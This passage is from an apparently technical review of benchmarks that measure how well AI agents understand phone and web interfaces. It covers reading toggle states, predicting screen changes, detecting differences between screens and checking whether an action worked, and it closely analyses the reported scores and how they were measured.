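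Accuracy varied widely by type of action. GPT-5 was right about typing 91.4 per cent of the time but about ordinary clicks only 59.0 per cent. A click can have many different effects, whereas typing nearly always puts text into a field. The long press, which matters most on phones, has too few questions to judge. Every model's score on it is a multiple of one-thirteenth, so GPT-5's 84.6 per cent and Qwen3-VL-32B's 38.5 per cent appear to represent 11 and 5 correct answers out of 13. At least three-quarters of the questions about single elements use screenshots at common desktop resolutions.

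*AutoGUI-v2* concludes that models' errors are not random, because models choose misleading options more often than unrelated ones. This is true of Qwen3-VL-8B, which chose a misleading option on 27.2 per cent of questions and an unrelated one on 15.7 per cent. But GPT-5 chose the two types at almost the same rate, 16.9 and 16.6 per cent, so about half of its errors did not come from confusing the element with similar ones.

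A second part of *AutoGUI-v2* comes closer to isolating knowledge of what controls do. Models had to find the same elements from descriptions of either their appearance or their function. Qwen3-VL-32B found 80.7 per cent by appearance and 71.1 per cent by function. Since the elements and the required precision did not change, the gap of about ten points is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy this model lost by not recognising functions. For UI-TARS-1.5 the gap was about 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better by function (67.7 per cent) than by appearance (55.5 per cent), perhaps because it had written the functional descriptions itself.

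### Picking out the elements that matter for a task

*What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents UI Comprehension-Bench, which tests whether a model can locate the elements relevant to a task, describe what they do and choose the right action. Its 26,207 samples come from phones, computers and the web and contain almost 1.6 million elements, of which fewer than 4 per cent are relevant.

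Li and colleagues multiply the three scores to get an overall score. GPT-4o scored 22.5, 30.7 and 11.8 per cent, or 0.8 per cent overall. GUI-Owl-7B scored 61.9, 21.1 and 41.0 per cent, or 5.4 per cent overall. Multiplying makes models look worse than they are, since a model with 80 per cent on each part would get only 51 per cent overall.

The separate scores need care too. The location score for an element is

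1 − *d*/*D*

where *d* is the distance between the predicted and the correct position and *D* is the diagonal of the screen. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, a prediction 312 pixels too high would probably land on another row, yet it still scores 88 per cent. The description score measures similarity to text that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o itself scored only 30.7 per cent on it, although it had the advantage of knowing the correct action when it wrote the reference text.

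Li and colleagues tested whether understanding screen elements helps an agent act by giving models true or false information about those elements on the harder half of AndroidControl, the set of recorded Android tasks. With true information, the success rate on single steps rose from 53.6 to 72.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 37.5 to 53.8 per cent for GUI-Owl-7B.

These gains overstate the value of knowing what elements do. GPT-4o was shown the correct action when it selected the relevant elements, and its entries include the elements' positions. The hints therefore narrow down the answer and solve much of the grounding problem. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at giving positions rose from 6.9 to 62.9 per cent, and a better understanding of functions could hardly explain that rise alone.

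False information lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 4.0 points and GUI-Owl-7B's by 1.7, less than one might expect. The models may have relied on the screenshot when it conflicted with the description, which would be reassuring, or they may have made little use of the description when it did not point to a plausible target.

### The same job in a different app

Someone who can set an alarm in one clock app can usually set one in another. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* tests whether agents can do the same. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 tasks in ten categories, including clocks, calendars, contacts and maps. Agents attempt each task in an app from AndroidWorld, the standard live test, and in several other apps that do the same job, with the same instruction, starting conditions and definition of success. The benchmark uses 11 apps from AndroidWorld and 41 new ones.

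On average, 11 agents completed 38.7 per cent of tasks in the original apps and 27.3 per cent in the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the largest drops, from 81.1 to 52.1 per cent on tasks taken from AndroidWorld and from 79.0 to 58.9 per cent on newly written tasks.

UI Voyager-4B seems to have learned the particular tasks in AndroidWorld more than the apps themselves. It completed 53.9 per cent of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 23.2 per cent of new tasks in the same apps. The new tasks were not harder in general, since the average across all agents was almost the same for both sets.

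The new apps may just be harder to use than AndroidWorld's mostly simple ones, and success rates varied widely among them. The test's designers confirmed that a person could complete every task, but not that people would find all the apps equally easy. Without human success rates, the 11-point drop is best treated as a mixture of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

Poor grounding does not seem to explain the drop. When Gemini 3.1 Pro planned the actions and a separate specialist model located the elements, success still fell by 12.8 points on the AndroidWorld tasks and 27.3 points on the new ones.

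In another test, five of the agents received a list of sub-goals that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the instruction alone, without seeing the app. In five categories, including messages and clocks, the lists raised success from 37.8 to 40.9 per cent. The gain was larger in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points), although both estimates are uncertain. In the other five categories, including notes and calendars, success fell from 18.3 to 14.8 per cent.

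This fits the high scores for ordering steps on GUI Knowledge Bench. Capable models know that creating an alarm means opening the clock, adding an alarm, setting the time and saving it. An unfamiliar app requires more specific knowledge that a general plan cannot supply, such as whether the "add" button is hidden in a menu or whether closing the page saves the alarm.

### Training on manuals and tutorials

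Manuals and tutorials contain the specific knowledge that a general plan lacks. To train GUI-Owl-1.5, Xu and colleagues collected software documentation, forum posts and how-to answers, which a language model rewrote as questions and answers. They also trained GUI-Owl-1.5 to predict how an action changes the screen. Another model, such as Claude 4.5, described what had changed after a recorded action, and GUI-Owl-1.5 learned to produce that description from the action and the screen before it.

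Xu and colleagues built GUI-Owl-1.5 on the Qwen3-VL model family, so the closest available comparison is with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. That model scored 67.8 per cent on GUI Knowledge Bench, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct scored 72.9. The gains were largest for the details of actions (10 points) and their effects (8 points), while the score for the functions of controls fell by a point. This pattern looks more like the result of practice with changing screens than of training on manuals. However, the comparison covers all of GUI-Owl-1.5's additional training, including practice on whole tasks, so it cannot separate the effects of the two.

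*HyMobileAgent* describes a more elaborate use of tutorials from videos, manuals and online posts. Software finds material about particular apps, and a language model discards anything irrelevant. Each video is then cut into clips, one per sub-task, and a "teacher" model describes what the user is doing in each clip. The teacher also has access to later parts of the video, which helps it infer why the user tapped a particular button.

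The developers turn these descriptions into two kinds of training example. A planning example pairs one screenshot with the user's goal, the remaining steps and the next action. A transition example shows the screen before and after an action and describes which elements appeared, disappeared, moved or changed state.

*HyMobileAgent* reports that on two standard tests of locating screen elements, most failures with icons came from not knowing what the icon meant rather than from pointing imprecisely. The developers therefore collected captioned icons and used them to write questions about what the icons do. They also placed the icons in artificial screens for the model to find.

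HyMobileAgent completed 82.6 per cent of AndroidWorld tasks, but that score is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the tutorials contributed. The agent had also practised on about 500 AndroidWorld devices in its last stage of training, so its success there may not carry over to other apps. It completed 42 per cent of the 150 tasks in its developers' own test, which uses real devices and includes popular commercial apps and small programs that run inside WeChat.

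Li and colleagues report a separate gain from teaching a model what elements mean. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. They began with rewards for choosing the right action and locating the right elements. Adding a reward for describing those elements correctly raised the success rate on AndroidControl's harder tasks by 11.1 points for the smaller model and 13.7 points for the larger one. Both the training and the test data came partly from AndroidControl, so the gains may be smaller in apps outside the training data.

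## Reading the state of a control on a still screen

A standard Android switch takes up about 137 by 84 pixels on a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400, but some tests shrink screenshots heavily before a model sees them. *EvoGUI* (2026), a test of how well models understand changes between screens, limits the longer side of each image to 512 pixels. In a phone screenshot reduced to that size, the switch would measure about 29 by 18 pixels, roughly the width of a single image patch. The model would have to tell on from off by a small area of colour and the position of a tiny knob.

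Many agents get much sharper images. Even the older Claude models, which shrink such images, would receive one in which the switch is about 90 by 55 pixels. A model that misreads switches in a test with small images may therefore read them correctly on a real phone.

### A test built from 40,918 toggles

Most of the evidence on switches comes from *See, Think, Act*. The researchers took phone screenshots from six public collections, choosing those paired with instructions such as "turn on" or "disable". Software outlined every tappable element on each screen. Two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then separately judged whether each element was a toggle, meaning a switch, checkbox or button with two lasting states. They also labelled what each toggle controlled and whether it was on or off. The researchers kept the 40,918 toggles on which both models agreed.

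They then removed the outlines and gave each toggle two instructions. For example, if a notification switch is on, "turn off notifications" requires a tap on the switch, while "turn on notifications" requires the agent to declare the task complete without tapping. This produced 81,836 samples, 73,652 for training and 8,184 for testing. Half of the samples in each set need a tap, so an agent that always taps with perfect aim would score 50 per cent, as would one that always declares the task complete.

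About 92 per cent of the test samples come from Android in the Wild, a 2023 collection. A sample prompt in the paper describes a screen of 412 by 732 pixels, on which a standard switch would measure about 52 by 32. If many of the screenshots are that small, the test is harder than reading a modern phone screen at full resolution.

For a fully correct response, the agent must choose the right action and, if it taps, hit the right place. A tap just outside the toggle can still count if it is off from the labelled point by no more than 4 per cent of the screen's dimensions. On a 1,080 by 2,400 screen, that allows 43 pixels sideways or 96 up or down. Similar tests usually allow 14 per cent, which would accept taps on neighbouring rows.

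The table gives percentages for the agents without any special prompt or training. The first column of figures covers all the samples. Each of the other columns covers either the half that needed a tap or the half that did not.

| Model | Fully correct | Tap needed: chose to tap | Tap needed: hit the toggle | No tap needed: tapped anyway | No tap needed: hit the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
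| GPT-5 | 37.1 | 91.9 | 15.3 | 36.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 48.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 98.9 | 21.9 | 60.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 66.4 | 96.2 | 53.9 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 54.1 | 97.6 | 49.3 | 40.4 | 12.6 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0 | 98.5 | 52.1 | 64.1 | 28.7 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5 | 94.3 | 54.9 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1 | 95.4 | 60.0 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6 | 95.0 | 49.0 | 39.2 | 14.7 |

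### Poor aim and unnecessary taps

GPT-5 scored 37 per cent overall, mostly because it tapped in the wrong place. When the toggle needed a tap, GPT-5 nearly always tapped, but about five in six of those taps missed. If we ignore where it tapped, its choice between tapping and stopping was correct on 75.4 per cent of all samples, where chance is about 50 per cent. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 68.7 per cent and Qwen2-VL-72B on 87.6 per cent. Naming the state of a marked control may be easier, since o3 got 83 per cent of such questions right in Shi and colleagues' test.

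The test may also make the proprietary models' aim look worse than it is. The researchers gave them a prompt written for UI-TARS, and the printed version of the prompt does not specify whether positions should be in pixels or on a grid from 0 to 1,000. Some misses could therefore come from mismatched units, which may also have affected Gemini 2.5 Pro in Shi and colleagues' practical tasks.

Poor aim also hides how much harm an agent could do. When the toggle was already in the state the user wanted, GPT-5 tapped anyway 36.1 per cent of the time but hit the toggle in only 3.0 per cent of cases. With better aim and the same choices, it would undo users' settings far more often.

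Some of the unnecessary taps were probably aimed at other elements, though. For all nine models, a smaller share of taps landed on the toggle when it was already set correctly than when it needed changing. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the shares were 31 and 56 per cent.

### The bias towards tapping

The nine agents tapped in 21 to 64 per cent of the samples that needed no tap, but wrongly declared the task complete in only 0.8 to 3.7 per cent of those that needed one. If they misread toggles at random and otherwise acted sensibly, the two error rates would be about the same.

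Training may be one cause. In recorded tasks, a person told to turn on the Wi-Fi will usually find it off and tap the switch, so a model can learn to tap without checking. The instruction also implies that the switch is off, because people rarely ask to turn on something that is already on.

To test how much better perception would help, the researchers told the agents each toggle's labelled state. The rate at which OS-Atlas-7B tapped when no tap was needed fell only from 64.1 to 61.7 per cent. UI-TARS-7B's rate fell from 48.3 to 42.7 per cent, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's barely changed. Misreading therefore cannot be the main cause of these three agents' unnecessary taps. Qwen2-VL-72B's rate fell from 20.7 to 7.7 per cent, which suggests that misreading caused most of its unnecessary taps.

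The bias extends beyond switches. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, paired Android screenshots with impossible instructions, such as tapping a red button when every visible button is blue. The correct response was to stop and report the problem. When the instruction conflicted with the screen, GPT-5 stopped only 1.1 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped 11.5 per cent of the time, although they got 76.2 and 69.7 per cent of ordinary instructions right. Some agents noted the conflict in their reasoning but acted anyway.

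The scoring is strict, since an agent that scrolls down to look for a red button may be acting sensibly. But agents can also do much better when told to check that an instruction is feasible. When Huang and colleagues added a prompt to do this, GPT-5 stopped in 48.4 per cent of these cases and did no worse on ordinary instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped in 42.2 per cent, but its score on ordinary instructions fell by 2.5 points.

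### Errors in the toggle labels

*See, Think, Act* reports a hand check of 200 of its labels, in which 91 per cent of the states and 92.5 per cent of the functions were right. Because some state labels were wrong, some of the taps that the test counts as unnecessary were correct.

However, wrong labels cannot explain the tapping bias. Because 9 per cent of the state labels were wrong, about 9 per cent of the samples labelled as needing a tap showed toggles that were already set as the user wanted. A perfect agent would declare the task complete on those samples, but none of the nine agents did so on more than 3.7 per cent of the samples labelled as needing a tap.

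Requiring two models to agree removes only the errors that they do not share. From 100 samples, the researchers estimated that one model labelled a toggle correctly 81 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are these two rates and the models err independently, the share of matching labels that are right is

*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))

which comes to about 94.5 per cent. The hand check found slightly fewer correct labels, as one would expect if some designs misled both models.

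Qwen2-VL-72B's leading score should be treated with particular caution because the model was also one of the two labellers. The toggles were outlined when it labelled them but not when it took the test. Even so, if it consistently misreads a toggle design, the answer key could contain the same error.

### Prompting agents to check the state

In another experiment, the researchers added an instruction to pay attention to the toggle's state. The rate of unnecessary taps fell from 36.1 to 15.0 per cent for GPT-5, from 60.1 to 33.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 64.1 to 43.6 per cent for OS-Atlas-7B. The rates for AgentCPM-GUI-8B and Qwen2-VL-72B hardly changed.

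*See, Think, Act* concludes that prompting offers no fundamental improvement. This fairly describes the overall scores, since GPT-5 still got only 46.4 per cent of the samples fully right. A reminder to check the state does not help an agent hit the switch, and GPT-5 hit only 15.8 per cent of the toggles that needed a tap. The paper also suggests that a prompt does little to teach an agent to stop when a switch is already on.

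But the prompt, which added only one instruction, more than halved GPT-5's unnecessary taps. It also made GPT-5 slightly less likely to tap when a tap was needed. The model chose to tap on 87.3 per cent of those samples, down from 91.9 per cent.

### Training agents to compare two states

*See, Think, Act* proposes a remedy called state-aware reasoning, or StaR. The agent first writes down the toggle's current state, then works out from the instruction which state the user wants, and compares the two. It taps the toggle if they differ and declares the task complete if they match.

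A prompt describing these steps raised UI-TARS-7B's overall score from 47.5 to 62.9 per cent but barely changed AgentCPM-GUI-8B's. The researchers therefore trained four agents on the 73,652 training samples, with the reasoning written out for each sample. They mixed in recorded tasks from three other collections to preserve the agents' general skills. When a task involved a toggle that had not yet appeared on the screen, the written reasoning included this fact, so the agents learned to use the method only where it applied.

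| Agent | Fully correct, before → after | Tap needed: hit the toggle, before → after | No tap needed: tapped anyway, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 44.0 → 79.7 | 52.1 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 3.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 47.5 → 77.9 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 48.3 → 3.5 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.1 → 79.0 | 60.0 → 60.5 | 30.7 → 2.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.6 → 77.6 | 49.0 → 58.9 | 39.2 → 3.7 |

The agents almost stopped making unnecessary taps, but they still missed about two in five toggles that needed a tap. Only OS-Atlas-7B and UI-TARS-7B achieved the paper's headline gain of over 30 points in overall accuracy.

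Much of the benefit seems to have come from training on examples in which the right response was to leave the toggle alone. The researchers trained another version of OS-Atlas-7B that never wrote down the current state, and its rate of unnecessary taps still fell from 64.1 to 16.0 per cent. The full method lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. Both versions were trained on almost 37,000 of these examples.

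The trained agents also scored suspiciously high. Their choices between tapping and stopping matched the labels on about 96 per cent of the test samples, but only about 91 per cent of the state labels were right, so an agent that read every toggle correctly would have scored about 91 per cent. The trained agents had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes, since the same two models labelled the training and test samples. If the 91 per cent figure holds for the test set, the agents' true accuracy on this choice was between about 87 and 95 per cent.

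The researchers also set 20 live tasks on a simulated Android phone, where a two-part task could earn half a point. Training raised OS-Atlas-7B's total from 2 to 11 and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 4 to 8.5. UI-TARS-7B's rose only from 7 to 8, which could easily be chance. One task was to turn on the Wi-Fi when it was already on. The untrained OS-Atlas-7B misread it as off, tapped the switch, and then kept turning the Wi-Fi on and off until the attempt failed. The trained version correctly read it as on and stopped.

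The effects on more general tasks were mixed. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded tasks that span several apps, UI-TARS-7B's success rate on whole tasks rose from 7.1 to 20.2 per cent after training, while AgentCPM-GUI-8B did worse. The training also included GUI-Odyssey's own training tasks, so StaR may not account for all of UI-TARS-7B's gain.

### Setting a control to an exact value

Many controls have more than two states. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can point to the place that would set a control to an exact state, such as 77.7 per cent on a volume slider. Its 2,209 cases cover 23 types of control, with 698 cases from phones, 701 from the web and 810 from desktop computers.

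For each screenshot, the model gives one point to show where the control is and another to show where to act. Human annotators drew a box around the whole control and a smaller one around the part that matters for the change, such as a slider's knob. They drew both boxes twice, once for the current layout and once for the layout after the change. The four measures compare the model's points with these boxes. The scores below are percentages for the phone screenshots.

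| Measure | Requirement | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | UGround-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | First point is on the control | 31.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Interaction | Second point is on the part to operate | 6.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Exact state at the control | First point is on the control's final position, and the state is right | 9.1 | 21.1 | 22.4 |
| Exact state at the operated part | Second point is on that part's final position, and the state is right | 6.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

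Ji and colleagues treat the last measure as the main one. UGround-7B, an open model specialised for locating elements, scored highest on it, both on phones and on average across the three platforms (22.8 per cent). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.5 per cent on phones.

These scores are low, but they are weak evidence of how well models read states. The default prompt gives both the current state and the target state, so the model mainly has to find the right place to act. Ji and colleagues also take the resulting state from the annotations rather than from operating the control, which probably explains why the second and fourth rows of the table are identical.

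To find out how much the models' pointing limited their scores, Ji and colleagues added hints. A helper model described the target and drew a box around it, and the tested model received the description and the box before choosing where to point. On phones, both together raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's exact-state score from 17.6 to 29.8 per cent. The description alone raised it to 17.9 per cent, and the box alone to 26.1 per cent.

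In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the helper. It could evidently draw a box around some targets that it missed when asked for a point, so part of its low score came from the answer format the test required. Its boxes raised OS-Atlas-7B's score on phones from 12.8 to 18.9 per cent but made little difference to the smaller ShowUI-2B.

Results also varied widely by type of control. UGround-7B hit the right part of 71.8 per cent of switches. It found 82.1 per cent of sliders but never hit the right part of one. To set a slider, the model has to work out where on the track the knob should end up, and there may be nothing marking that spot.

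The breakdown by control type seems incomplete. Its percentages fit a sample of 39 switches and 95 sliders, whereas the full test has 129 and 291. All eight models in the breakdown scored zero on date pickers, time pickers and dropdown menus, even at locating them. Ji and colleagues interpret the zeros as a persistent weakness, but the sample may have contained none of these controls.

The boxes are somewhat uncertain too. When two people annotated the same 200 cases, the median overlap between their boxes for the part to operate was 68 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. They agreed on the goal state in 93.0 per cent of cases with fixed options and 88.5 per cent of cases with numbers.

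The 2026 paper also still relies on old models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The first version of the test, *FineState-Bench* (2025), appeared in August 2025. The test's single-point format also prevents a model from checking where a slider stopped and adjusting it, as an agent on a real phone could.

### When the interface tree contradicts the screenshot

An agent that receives the interface tree does not have to judge a switch's state from a few pixels, but the tree may be out of date or wrong. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the screenshot and the structure disagree. The study used 120 web screenshots and changed one piece of text in the accompanying page structure, which plays the same role as a phone's interface tree. From the image alone, GPT-5.4 read the original text correctly 93 per cent of the time.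 When it also received the altered structure, it answered with the altered text in 51 per cent of the cases it had read correctly from the image alone.

A researcher who saw only the final answer might call this a misreading, even though the model could read the screen. Two people who saw both sources for a mixed sample of 120 cases rarely made the same mistake, following the conflicting structure only 3 per cent of the time.

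Telling GPT-5.4 to trust the screenshot reduced how often it followed the altered text from 51 to 5 per cent. A similar instruction did much less for four open models that had to choose an element from a structured list, and they still followed the altered text in 92 to 97 per cent of cases. Two other open models, which act by giving a position on the screen, followed it in only 3 to 4 per cent of web cases and 2 to 7 per cent of Android cases, even without such an instruction.

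Such conflicts also occur on phones without any tampering. In a collection of Android screens that people had re-annotated, 37.4 per cent had at least one tree entry with no visible counterpart. Zhang and colleagues asked models about 114 such entries after two people had confirmed that the elements were absent from the screen. Three open models reported 75 to 99 per cent of them as visible, while Qwen3-VL-30B reported 19 per cent.

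Models followed the tree less often when it conflicted with the screenshot about a control's type. When the tree described an Android icon, image or switch as text, five general-purpose models followed the screenshot in 80 to 98 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues did not test a tree that listed a switch as on when the screenshot showed that it was off.

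## Working out what changed between two screens

An agent turning off notifications has to compare the screenshots from before and after each tap to work out whether the tap did anything, what it changed and which screen should come next. A visible change doesn't prove success, because tapping the wrong row can also change the screen. A tap can also make progress without finishing the task, such as when it opens the notification page but the notifications are still on.

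### Three tests made from recorded web sessions

*EvoGUI* tests these abilities with 3,000 questions from two collections of recorded browser sessions, Mind2Web and WebLINX. They cover 120 web domains. All the screens are web pages, so the results are only indirect evidence about phones.

Each of the three tests has 1,000 questions. In the ordering test, the model gets three to five shuffled screenshots from one session and must put them all in the right order. In the action test, it gets two consecutive screens and must identify whether the user clicked, typed or selected an option between them. If the user typed or selected something, the model must also give the exact text. In the next-screen test, it gets one screen and two candidates, and must pick the candidate that came next in the recording.

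The answers come from the recordings, so nobody had to write them. But people checked the next-screen questions and removed those where the main difference came from something unrelated to the user's action, such as an advertisement or a page still loading.

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on all three tests among 28 model configurations released between 2024 and 2026. *EvoGUI* applies the standard correction for chance to each score and averages the results.

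| Test | Gemini 3 Flash | Random answers | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 58.3 | 8.0 | 50.3 / 92.0 | 54.7 |
| Action and exact text | 65.4 | 15.0 | 50.4 / 85.0 | 59.3 |
| Next screen | 83.6 | 49.9 | 33.7 / 50.1 | 67.3 |
| Average | | | | 60.4 |

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-lite came second with 50.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 43.4.

The baseline for the action test is too low. The correct answer to 461 of its 1,000 questions is a click, which needs no text, so a model that always answered "click" would score 46.1 per cent, three times the random baseline. Four of the 28 configurations scored below that, including GPT-5-nano, and GPT-5.4 scored less than five points above it. Using 46.1 as the baseline lowers Gemini 3 Flash's corrected score on this test from 59.3 to 35.8 and its average from 60.4 to 52.6, though it would still come first.

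Many models lean towards answering "click". UI-TARS-1.5-7B recognised 96.3 per cent of clicks but only 16.7 per cent of typing. Gemini 3 Flash was much more even, recognising 82.0 per cent of clicks and 69.6 per cent of typing.

### What helps with web pages and what doesn't

*EvoGUI* concludes that a model's size does not reliably predict its score, but this is true only of the larger models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the average score rose from 17.9 with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 28.4 with 2 billion, 35.4 with 9 billion, 39.6 with 27 billion and 43.8 with 122 billion, then fell to 39.5 with 397 billion.

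The comparison included only one model specialised for interfaces, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It scored 25.4, ten points below the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. But its base model is older, so its specialised training may not explain the gap.

Accuracy on the next-screen test depended heavily on where the wrong candidate came from. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 99.7 per cent of the time when the wrong screen came from a different session, 83.2 per cent when it came from the same website, and 67.9 per cent when it came from at least three steps later in the same session. In that last case, 13 of the 28 configurations did worse than random guessing. GPT-5-mini scored 38.7 per cent, which is too low to be bad luck on 333 questions, so it must have tended to prefer the later screen.

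One possible reason is that the later screen often looks closer to the user's goal, and some of the questions state that goal. The true next screen may also look almost the same as the starting one, for example after the user types a word. An agent with this tendency might expect one tap to take it further than it can. Nobody tried the wrong candidates on the live site, so some of them may also have been reachable in one step.

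Blurred images explain some errors, but not the ones models make when the wrong candidates are later screens. When the researchers raised the limit on screenshot size from 512 to 1,024 pixels for eight Qwen models, all eight improved on the action test, with Qwen3.5-27B rising from 54.8 to 62.6 per cent, and seven improved at ordering. With later screens as the wrong candidates, three improved, four got worse and one stayed the same.

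The researchers also replaced every screenshot with a black image. Qwen3.5-27B's ordering score fell from 28.1 to 7.4 per cent and its next-screen score from 70.8 to 49.1 per cent, both about chance level. Its accuracy at naming the type of action fell less, from 57.5 to 43.1 per cent, but always answering "click" would have scored slightly higher than that. The text of the questions therefore reveals little about the answers.

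### Predicting the next phone screen

Phone data show more clearly how well models anticipate what a tap will do. *MobileWorldBench* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 recorded Android transitions. GPT-4o wrote eight yes-or-no questions about the second screen of each, such as whether a search bar will appear. The model being tested answers them after seeing only the first screen and a description of the action. GPT-4o and human reviewers removed questions that were irrelevant or whose answers they disagreed on, leaving 1,787.

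People answered only 84.4 per cent of the questions correctly, because even experienced users cannot always tell what an app will do next. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.1 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7 and GPT-4o scored 66.0. If "yes" and "no" are equally common as correct answers, Gemini's score corrected for chance is 58 per cent.

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.3 per cent when it had to predict the second screen and 94.9 per cent when it was shown that screen, so most of its errors came from failing to predict what the app would do. But the second score probably overstates how well the model reads screens, because the reviewers kept only questions with clear answers, and each question specified what to look for.

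Predictions can also help an agent choose its next action. Li and colleagues had an agent propose several actions, describe the likely result of each and pick the most promising. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the agent's model, success on AndroidWorld rose from 46.9 to 50.8 per cent. When a smaller model trained on recorded transitions made the predictions, success reached 54.3 per cent. Scoring the proposed actions without predicting their results gave 49.1 per cent, so about five points of the 7.4-point gain came from the trained predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.7 points, or about three of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, which could be chance.

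### Naming what the user did on a phone

*GUITrans2Act* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs a phone version of the action test. A model is given the screens before and after an action and describes the action in a sentence. Software then splits the sentence into the type of action, its target and any text involved. The answer is correct only if every part that applies is right.

Doubao-Seed-2.0, the best of the general-purpose models, got 42.4 per cent of the actions right in Android-In-The-Zoo, a set of recorded Android tasks, but only 16.6 per cent in GUI-Odyssey's cross-app tasks. Teach VLM, which the researchers trained for this job from Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.8 and 43.0 per cent. GPT-4o scored 16.1 and 2.1 per cent, but the software had trouble splitting up its loosely worded answers, so these scores are a poor measure of what it understood.

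In a harder version of the task, the model sees a series of screens and lists every step the user took. *GUITrans2Act* reports a "redundant action rate", the share of listed steps that match nothing the user did. On Android-In-The-Zoo, this rate was 80.9 per cent for GPT-4o, 94.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 25.6 for Teach VLM. The paper concludes that general-purpose models invent large numbers of intermediate steps.

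That conclusion fits only one of these two general-purpose models. The rate also counts real steps that a model described wrongly. To separate the two, we can work out how many steps each model listed. Precision is the share of listed steps that are correct, and recall is the share of real steps that the model found, so

steps listed / steps taken = recall / precision

For Qwen3.5-9B, this ratio is 13.27 / 5.79, or 2.3 listed steps for every real one, so the model clearly made steps up. For GPT-4o, it is 16.70 / 19.15, or 0.87. GPT-4o listed fewer steps than the user took, so most of its errors must have been wrong descriptions or omissions rather than added steps.

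Invented steps matter most when an agent relies on its own account of what it has done. If that account wrongly includes opening the notification page, the agent may look for the switch on the wrong screen.

### Noticing a change without being told where to look

An agent usually has to notice what changed without a question pointing to it. *DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of web pages that were identical except for one property of one element, such as its colour, text or position. The model had to list any differences it saw. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 40.7 per cent of the changes, Claude Opus 4.7 31.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 30.5 per cent.

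These models are much more likely to miss a small change than to report one that isn't there. On 500 pairs of identical screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a difference 1.6 per cent of the time, and the other two models did so 0.4 per cent of the time.

Many of the missed changes would hardly matter to a phone agent. Models did worst on colour gradients, line spacing and the roundness of corners. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0 per cent of changes in the alignment of a row of content. Changes in wording matter more, because apps often use them to report that a setting has been saved or rejected. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at finding wording changes, found only 70.3 per cent of them.

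Software can locate the changes for the model. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a desktop system that compares two screenshots pixel by pixel, draws numbered red boxes around the areas that differ and marks where the agent clicked. The model still has to interpret the changes and decide which ones its click caused, since a changing clock or advertisement would also get a box.

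### Judging whether a tap worked

Agents can use this comparison to check every action. In *Coati*, a small, fast model looks at the screens before and after each action and compares them with the result the agent expected. It labels the outcome "success", "failed", "drifted", "unexpected" or "unknown", and the agent stops repeating an action that keeps failing on the same target.

*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such verdicts are. People checked 1,082 transitions from AndroidWorld and counted a step as good only if the action had its intended effect and helped with the task. The percentages below show how often each model judged good and bad steps correctly.

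| Model | Good steps accepted | Bad steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.5 | 94.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 |
| Q-Reflector | 86.8 | 76.1 |

GPT-5.2 rejected almost half of the good steps, which would make an agent redo work that had succeeded. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B missed more than two in five bad steps. Q-Reflector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 880 labelled transitions, was more balanced. GPT-5.2's errors may not all come from misreading the screen. A model could correctly identify that the time picker is open and still reject the step because the alarm isn't set yet.

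Even an imperfect check helped agents finish tasks. On 117 tasks in MobileWorld, a live phone test unrelated to *MobileWorldBench*, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 29.1 per cent without a separate check. It completed 41.9 per cent when it checked its own steps, 42.7 per cent when GPT-5.2 checked them and 46.2 per cent when Q-Reflector did. Most of the gain therefore came from having any check, and the agent completed four more tasks with Q-Reflector than with GPT-5.2.

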